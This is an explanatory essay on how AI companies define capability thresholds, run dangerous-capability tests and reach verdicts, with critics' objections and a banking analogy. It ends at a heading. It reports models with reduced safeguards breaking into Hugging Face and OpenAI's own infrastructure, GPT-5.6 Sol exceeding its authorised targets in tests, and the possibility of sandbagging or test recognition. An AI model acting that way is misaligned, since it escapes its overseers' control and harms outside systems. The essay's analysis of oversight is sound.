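# Who decides which dangerous-capability tests an AI company runs, and what the results mean

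## How an AI company tests for dangerous capabilities and reaches a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, regardless of whether its safeguards would normally prevent it. Testers might ask a model to work out why a step in growing a pathogen keeps failing, or have it try to break into a practice network. Testers learn little about a model's ability when it refuses. Users also find wordings that get around refusals, and anyone who steals a model can train it to stop refusing. So testers try to use a version that refuses almost nothing.

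Much of the testing measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. Repeating a textbook provides hardly any uplift, but working out why a beginner's cell culture died and telling them what to change may provide a lot.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models mostly run these tests on their own products. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. After testing, the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it. It reports the tests and its conclusion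 in a system card, the document it publishes with the model.

### The "if-then" idea

The frameworks grew out of a 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. A company commits in advance that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will put certain safeguards in place before going further, and will stop if it can't. This approach is attractive because nobody has to agree on when the danger will arrive. A company that thinks the worry is overblown gives up little by signing, since it expects that the tests will never find the dangerous capability.

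The first frontier AI safety policy began as a pilot in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's first version, a "Beta", followed on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a public archive of AI policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven include a commitment to elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

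An if-then commitment is only as good as the definition and testing of its "if" condition. In these frameworks, the company nearly always picks the ability, describes the level that triggers the commitment, chooses the tests and interprets the results.

### Which risks to track, and how much danger counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is a useful example because it sets out who decides what. Under the framework, OpenAI decides which risks to track, where to set the threshold, which models to cover, which tests to run, how to combine the results, and who signs off.

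OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, industry bodies and governments. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, one that OpenAI measures at every covered release, if the risk meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
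- the harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- the harm is "net new", so that nobody could bring it about in the same way with older tools (those of 2021, for instance);
- the harm is either immediate or beyond remedy.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet them, and left it to usage rules and monitoring. It moved nuclear and radiological capability to a lesser list of Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That list also includes sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. The measurability criterion is sensible, since a threshold that nobody can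 test for is close to useless, but it also means that a danger can stay off the main list because the science of testing for it is young.

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI uses it to set two thresholds. An AI model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

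| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal alone |
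| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A model that reaches the High level needs security controls during development and, in the biological and cyber categories, safeguards against misuse before outside users get it. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

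The thresholds in the table are mostly defined by terms such as "meaningful", "reasonably hardened" and "highly dangerous", so two careful people could disagree about whether a model crosses the same threshold. The only rate in the table is the fivefold speed-up. This reliance on descriptive terms may be unavoidable, because a threshold describes what would happen in the world, and nobody can observe that directly before release.

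### Which models and which tests

The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. Its examples are every frontier model OpenAI plans to release; agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) that substantially extend the frontier, even if only employees use them; and older models whose conditions of use change a lot, for instance when OpenAI lets customers retrain them. Smaller models that OpenAI makes from one already judged below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

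The decision to test is slightly circular, because the company has to guess how capable a model is before it knows whether to test it. The guess hardly matters for a flagship release, but it does for models in the middle of training, where OpenAI chooses a checkpoint to test only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

OpenAI then runs every covered model through what it calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that it can repeat for each release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, and release. Experts in the field wrote the questions, some of which cover skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant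 tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online.

These tests are proxies, because the threshold is whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, and no company will test that directly. The company instead tests whether the model can answer questions that such a novice would run into. How well the answers predict the real outcome is a matter of judgement, and the framework doesn't list the tests or the scores that count as indicative.

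OpenAI can also order a "deep dive", a slower and costlier study to check what the automated tests suggest. This might be a laboratory study with real participants, a session in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or work by an external evaluator. External evaluators are private or governmental bodies outside the company that test its models or review its assessments. The Safety Advisory Group requests a deep dive only when it wants more evidence, and OpenAI promises independent testing only when it judges that a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

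Elicitation can change all of these results. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). This is meant to approximate the most that a capable adversary could get out of the model. OpenAI still regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

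### From scores to a verdict

OpenAI's staff compile the results, and any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can determine that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated test results stayed below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend nothing further.

The group uses judgment, not a formula, to get from the scores to an answer. OpenAI writes that the determination draws on the test results and also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its one example of such evidence is information about how robust the tests' methods are. Suppose a model scores above the indicative threshold on laboratory troubleshooting, but biologists who spent a week with it think a novice would still fail. The group could decide that the model crossed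 the threshold, or it could ask for a longer study. It could probably also accept the biologists' view and decide that the model did not cross the threshold. The framework does not list that outcome for a model with high scores, but "holistic judgment" is broad enough to allow it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 companion document on how the company meets its legal obligations, explains that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. A model that cannot answer a beginner's questions about laboratory work will not be much help to a beginner, but one that answers them all might still be no help at the bench. A low score can therefore support a rule-out, a finding that the model lacks the dangerous capability, while a high score mainly removes the basis for that finding.

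The company also decides what happens next. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold as a precaution, without direct evidence that the model had crossed it, because it could not rule that out. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model named Astra.

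The rule-out rests on a low score, and OpenAI itself calls such scores a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score shows very little if the testers did not try hard enough or the model performed below its ability. OpenAI writes that it takes this uncertainty into account, but it does not give a margin.

### Who signs off

When a model is over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how harm could still occur, which safeguards are in place to prevent it, and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones.

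OpenAI can also adjust the safeguards it requires in response to other companies' releases. Its marginal-risk clause allows this if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

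All of this is advice to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to release and how much remaining risk to accept. It also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can act without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board, which ranks above the chief executive, can reverse a decision if it finds that necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

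So below the board, the person who makes the final decision also appoints the people who weigh the evidence. Most companies handle most decisions this way, and it doesn't prove that the decisions are bad. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. The public gets the system card, in which OpenAI may redact or summarise material to protect safety or intellectual property.

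### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, partly because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and most of the document dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A security failure in July also prompted the rewrite. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The admission is awkward because OpenAI's procedure depends heavily on the company's advance guess about a model.

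There was still no sign of a published rewrite by early December 2026, so version 2 appears to remain in force. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement linked to the April 2025 version, in which OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its written policy. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration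 and said that it was still working on a framework to codify it. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing a safety review at each step from research to use by employees to release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee keep their roles in that account, but it says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

It is less clear who now does the testing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and spread its duties among senior staff elsewhere. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI also gave four external evaluators deep access to its models and systems, but none of them takes over the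 capability verdict, and the tasks listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mostly concern alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring.

When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a threshold far below the older definition of severe harm. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as categories. However, OpenAI set no levels for manipulation, so no test result can yet trigger anything in that category. It called its approach to manipulation exploratory and said that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

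### The same decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other companies have answered the same questions differently. In December 2025 METR compared companies' frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's threat models covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous AI research, and cyber operations. DeepMind covered those areas too, and added harmful manipulation and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). So DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, though both companies presumably looked at much the same evidence.

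The biological thresholds also differ. OpenAI's High level concerns a novice who creates a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent in version 2.2 required that a model significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. DeepMind's concerned actors with low to medium resources and was measured by the additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. A model could in principle cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. The three companies are closer on elicitation, and all say they try to bring out a model's full ability.

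Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2. Its February 2026 rewrite introduced the Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the risk from its models, so Anthropic now publishes part of its reasoning on a schedule instead of only when it launches a model. The company still writes the assessment itself. METR found that all twelve policies included some intention of internal or external oversight, which is much weaker than giving an outsider the decision.

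A few companies have tried to leave less to judgement. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Microsoft defends thresholds described in words because they stay flexible while understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. A numerical threshold makes the verdict more mechanical, but someone still has to choose the benchmark and the passing score.

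OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when its leaders proposed shared capability limits for the whole industry, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model crosses each one. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published came from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

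## The case against letting developers choose the tests and judge the results

Outsiders can't check the figures behind OpenAI's proposed industry limits, and critics make a similar complaint about capability verdicts. After OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the Michael Dukakis Institute objected in *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026) that the level is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The institute, which wants a registry of models that have crossed capability thresholds, added that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a competitor's model had passed the same threshold under another name.

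SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, complained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had set no risk tolerance, a stated amount of risk they would accept. Its chief executive, Siméon Campos, later gave the companies credit for writing their plans down at all, but in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) he called many of the plans "far from what experts consider to be adequate".

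MIRI, a nonprofit that thinks disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, uses harsher wording in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It accuses the companies of claiming to manage risk responsibly "without showing their work". When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had largely given up hard commitments. In his view, it would now make "reasonable-to-us arguments" and decide that the benefits exceeded the risks, leaving everyone else to choose whether to trust its leadership.

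These critics are making at least three different claims:

- the company has a financial interest in the answer;
- each of its choices can be defended singly, while the sum of them favours release;
- outsiders cannot tell honest judgement from motivated judgement.

None of the three arguments depends on anyone having lied. A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Defensible choices by well-meaning people can add up to a wrong verdict. The argument about outsiders is that they would struggle to detect bad faith, not that it has occurred. Only a stronger accusation, that a company knew its model was over a threshold and reported otherwise, requires bad faith. Mowshowitz doesn't make that accusation, and he writes that the change in policy does not mean Anthropic has stopped caring about safety.

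### The company's stake in the answer

OpenAI has a stake in its own findings because it avoids extra safeguards if it finds a model below High, while a Critical finding requires them even before release. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, the safeguards for Astra included stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all the model's activity, and a restricted period before employees could use it for coding. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply.

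The company collects the revenue from releasing a model, while most of the harm from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack would fall on people who had no say in the release. So even a company that weighs its own gains and losses perfectly will accept more risk than the public would want. No outside standard corrects for this, because there is no universal standard for an acceptable level of risk (*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, 2024).

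Competition adds to the pressure. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release, while American companies raced to get new ones to market. A tester who runs out of time is much more likely to miss an ability the model has than to credit it with one it lacks. Low scores support the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a rushed test tends to favour release even if nobody wants it to. A competitor's release can also weaken safeguards directly. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, five other companies' frameworks contain something like OpenAI's marginal-risk clause.

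Astra suggests that money does not settle every verdict. OpenAI put its flagship in its most dangerous category, at some cost, and the Michael Dukakis Institute credits the company with disclosing facts against its own interest. But the verdict did not block the release. Two days later, OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations, with the advanced cyber abilities withheld.

A company also has reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which would ruin its reputation and possibly the company itself. So the conflict of interest doesn't show that any particular verdict is wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, however honest she is. Hiring an evaluator may not be enough, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a stake too, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence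 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similar imbalance of power.

### How defensible choices add up

Scientists know this problem from their own work. Suppose a researcher tests whether a diet lowers blood pressure. Under the usual statistical standard, she has a 5% chance of reporting an effect if the diet does nothing. But she could measure after four weeks or eight, include or exclude people who cheated on the diet, and look at the whole group or only those who began with high blood pressure, all for decent reasons. If the diet does nothing and she tries ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

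She can bias the result without trying all ten and hiding nine. She might run one analysis, find the result disappointing, notice a real weakness in her method, and switch to a better one. If she had liked the first result, she probably wouldn't have looked for the weakness. Psychologists call this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom", and the usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data.

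A company testing an AI model has at least as many choices. Besides picking the tests, its staff decide which tools to give the model, how long to spend drawing out its abilities, which humans to compare it with, and what score should cause concern. Developers set different thresholds, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they also differ in how often they test and in the safety margins they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some of these differences may be mistakes, but more likely, several answers are defensible, so the results can depend on who makes the choices even when no one makes a mistake.

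A single choice by the company, such as how many attempts to give the model, can greatly change the score. A model that solves a hacking problem 30% of the time scores 30% if it gets one attempt, but 97% if it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts. The company could reasonably defend one attempt on the grounds that an attacker would get only one chance before the defenders noticed, or ten on the grounds that the attacker could practise on a copy of the target.

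Critics argue that a developer's financial interest tilts these choices toward release, although a nervous company could use the same choices to exaggerate the danger. If a test produces an alarming score a week before launch, staff look for a flaw in the test, and they may well find a real one. They look less hard when the score is reassuring, so they are more likely to miss errors that made the model seem safe. The corrections can therefore be biased as a whole even if each one is valid.

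### Five tests and the rule for combining them

The most important choice is probably how to turn several scores into one verdict. Suppose a company runs five tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others.

If the company lets any one low score rule the danger out, the model has to score high on all five tests to raise an alarm. The chance of that is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the company misses the danger 67% of the time. If the company instead lets any one high score raise the alarm, with the same model, tests and scores, it misses the danger only when all five scores are low. The chance of that is 0.2^5, or 0.03%.

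The picture reverses for a harmless model. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging one. A company that acts on any single high score will now raise a false alarm 67% of the time, and one that requires five high scores will do so 0.03% of the time. In between there are compromises:

| High scores needed to raise the alarm | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm on a harmless model |
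|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

False alarms delay useful products and can subject legitimate biologists and security researchers to safeguards that block their work. Statistics can't determine how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is a thousand times worse will want a rule near the top of the table, and someone who thinks the two are about equally bad will want one in the middle.

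There are reasonable arguments for both the most lenient and the strictest rules for interpreting mixed results. Making a biological weapon takes several steps, and a novice who fails at one of them has no weapon, so a low score on a single necessary step could justify ruling out the capability. But any low score may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, so a high score on one test should perhaps count for more than low scores on the others. A committee that sees mixed results can sincerely adopt whichever argument supports the conclusion it prefers.

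OpenAI's indicative thresholds remove some of this freedom, but OpenAI still relies on "holistic judgment" rather than a fixed rule for combining scores. When a company's framework has no such rule, its staff can in effect choose a row of the table after seeing the scores.

Real tests are not independent. A model that performs below its ability on one biology test will probably do so on the next, particularly if the same team set up both with the same tools. Suppose weak elicitation spoils all five tests at once 10% of the time, and each test still misses the danger 20% of the time overall. A company that acts on any single high score now misses a dangerous model about 10% of the time, up from 0.03%. One that accepts any single low score as a rule-out misses it about 50% of the time, down from 67%. The choice of rule still changes the miss rate fivefold. But a company that runs many similar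 tests gets much less protection than it would from the same number of independent ones, and even a cautious rule doesn't help when all the tests fail for the same reason.

### What outsiders can see

*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. A system card includes a conclusion and the results the company chose to publish, but it usually leaves out the tests that staff considered and dropped, the committee's arguments, and what the committee would have concluded from different scores.

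Two companies could get the same mixed test results and both conclude that a novice would still fail. One company's committee might reach that conclusion honestly after a week of argument, while the other's knows the launch date and looks for a reason to reach it. Both could publish the same paragraph about weighing all the evidence, and readers couldn't tell from it which committee had judged honestly.

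OpenAI's account of Astra's behaviour raises the same difficulty. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given an impossible task would go beyond its authorised targets or stop and ask for help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. The test measures behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but, as the Michael Dukakis Institute points out, OpenAI again designed it, ran it and reported the results. Astra may be that much better behaved, but it may also have recognised the test, or the test may have been too similar to what OpenAI had trained it on. Outsiders have little besides OpenAI's reputation to help them judge which explanation is right.

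MIRI asks the companies to publish probabilities for their beliefs so that others can criticise them. That would help with the reasoning, though a company could still reach its published probability by convenient steps. Outside reviews might help more, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged the existing ones "far from independent".

If outsiders can't tell honest judgement from motivated judgement, then critics outside the company can't show that a given verdict was motivated. An honest company can't prove its honesty either, so it has its own reason to want someone else to check.

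### When banks measured their own risk

Banking offers a better test of self-assessment than AI does, because a bank's forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, studied what happened when Germany let banks use their own risk models to decide how much protection they needed against losses.

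Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks generally want to hold less of it. Under the older rules, the capital required for a loan to a company hardly depended on the borrower. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks instead estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then required less capital for loans with lower estimates.

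The bank had to get its supervisor's approval first. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied, mostly the largest ones, and supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time over several years. So for a while, the same bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some loans but not for others.

Behn and colleagues used this delay as a natural experiment. They compared estimates for firms that borrowed in the same year from at least two of these banks, where one bank's estimate determined its capital requirement and the other's did not. A default on one loan generally puts a borrower in default on all of them, so the two estimates should have been about equal. But the reported probability of default was 22 to 29% lower where it determined the bank's capital requirement.

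Across almost 300,000 loan records from 2008 to 2012, the averages look like this (the interest rates come from a smaller set of loans):

| | Estimate set the bank's capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had reported as safer, and supervisors did not see those rates. This is the most damaging finding because it suggests that the banks knew about the risk and priced it in.

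The gap was also largest on the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in estimated risk saved the most capital under the formula. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans.

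The extra error came from new lending, and the banks do not seem to have tampered crudely with their estimates. When a group of loans moved to the new system, the banks did not suddenly cut their estimates for existing borrowers, which supervisors would have noticed. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. Bank staff may have given less weight to unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, in a series of small omissions that would each be hard to object to.

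Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging outright fraud. They also consider an innocent explanation. The bank with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the loan, so new loans concentrate wherever a model underestimates risk. They can't rule this out, but the interest rates suggest that it isn't the whole story. The problem arose even though supervisors had approved every one of these models. The supervisors had hundreds to examine and looked at them one at a time.

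### Where the parallel with AI fails

The largest difference is that researchers can count the borrowers who default each year, but they have no such count of biological weapons made with the help of an AI model. The banking study shows that trained professionals in supervised firms produced lower risk estimates when high ones cost their employer money, but because of this difference it can't show that AI companies understate danger. AI companies may not have the same bias, but if they do, it could be much harder to find.

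A bank also saved some capital with every small reduction in an estimate, while an AI company gains mainly when a verdict changes from "crossed" to "not crossed". Any bias should therefore be strongest for models close to a threshold. Astra's evaluation may be weak evidence about those cases, because the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which would have made a verdict well below Critical hard to defend.

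AI companies have more room for interpretation than the banks did, which strengthens the critics' case. "Meaningful help" to a novice lacks the clear definition that default within a year has, and in most cases no supervisor has to approve a company's tests before it relies on them. The critics' case is weaker in another respect, because an AI company can revise its own framework, whereas no bank could rewrite Basel II. A company that finds a threshold too burdensome can change it openly, so it has less need to bias the result.

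The banking evidence doesn't clearly favour handing the tests to someone else, either. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their behaviour to those models too. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), found that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits the banks' discretion, but it mainly recommended simpler rules, such as a minimum amount of capital based on a bank's total assets, regardless of their estimated risk. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to require the same safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever its test results. Companies would then gain nothing from a favourable verdict, but they would have to put expensive safeguards on many models that don't need them.

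## The case for leaving these decisions with developers

Requiring the same safeguards for every large model would disregard most of what a company's staff know about their own model. Developers can object to this without claiming to be disinterested. They argue that someone has to choose the tests and interpret the results, and that anyone else would make more mistakes. They point to their expertise, the speed of AI progress, the immaturity of the science, the danger of publishing tests, and the side effects of rigid thresholds.

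### What the builders know

Developers can test a model before anyone else can. If they find halfway through training that it has become much better at finding software flaws, they can strengthen the safeguards before anyone outside uses it. Business Standard gives this chance to fix weaknesses early as one reason companies test in-house. Developers also control the versions that refuse almost nothing, and they know which tools and settings bring out a model's full ability. An outsider who gets only the public version two weeks before launch will see many refusals and could mistake them for inability. Developers argue that they should run the tests and interpret the results because they have the access and the experience.

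Safety is another reason not to share these versions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full cyber ability, and that the models then broke into Hugging Face. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, despite controls meant to isolate them. A developer could reasonably conclude that such versions should exist in as few places as possible. But the incident also counts against the argument that developers should decide because they know their models best, since OpenAI knew more about these models than anyone and still underestimated them.

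Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to run the tests, but it doesn't by itself justify letting them judge the results. Drug companies usually run the trials of their own drugs, and a regulator decides whether the results justify selling the drug. The company will always know more about the drug than the regulator does, but few people think it should therefore approve its own products.

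A verdict also requires knowledge that AI developers may lack. Judging whether an answer would get a novice past a difficult laboratory step takes expertise in biology, and intelligence agencies are the ones equipped to judge whether hostile groups are looking for that kind of help. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only developers are competent to test them.

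Developers can reply that judging a test's results is hard to separate from running the test. Suppose a model scores 35% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The engineer who ran it may know that the image-reading tool kept crashing and that the model would probably have scored 60% if the tool had worked. A reviewer who reads only the final report sees 35%. That reviewer lacks important information, but could get it if allowed to question the engineer and order another run. In this example, the missing information makes the model look safer than it is, so it matters a lot whether the engineer has a reason to mention the crashes.

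### Rules that go out of date

Fixed tests soon stop being useful when models improve quickly. If the last model scored 96%, the test can barely distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. A test can also end up measuring the wrong thing. Written questions suited models that mostly answered questions, but they reveal less about a model that runs code, uses tools and works through long tasks. Business Standard notes that some risks don't appear in the response to any single question.

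A company can replace an outdated test in a week, but a legislature might take years, and developers would have to spend staff time on an uninformative test until then. Developers conclude that they need the freedom to change tests and thresholds as they learn. Anthropic used similar reasoning about safeguards when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company now considers it "overly rigid" to specify measures for capability levels that are still far off.

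This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against letting an outsider choose them, because a law can specify who chooses the tests without specifying the tests. Congress could, for example, require companies to use methods that a government agency had approved within the last six months. OpenAI itself asks for institutions that can "update standards over time".

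Companies also don't always use the freedom they have. OpenAI declared Astra Critical under a framework it had meant to update first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite conclusion from the speed of progress. In an essay that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered in June, he argued that governments need to start on binding rules now because legislation moves so slowly.

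The developers' better reply points to how government has behaved. In *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described how the Trump administration began holding back frontier models in June 2026. It revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the administration's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the officials refusing permission, knew what a company had to do to get it.

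The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had the most relevant expertise but was hardly involved. Officials had dismissed its new head within days of the appointment, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was still regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

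An official without a standard can't tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one, so the safest choice for the official is to refuse. The result is delay rather than a judgement about the model. Ball didn't conclude that developers should decide alone, though. He agreed with the administration that something had to be done about catastrophic risk, but complained that it had neither a standard nor the people to write one.

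### Why developers don't want a score to decide

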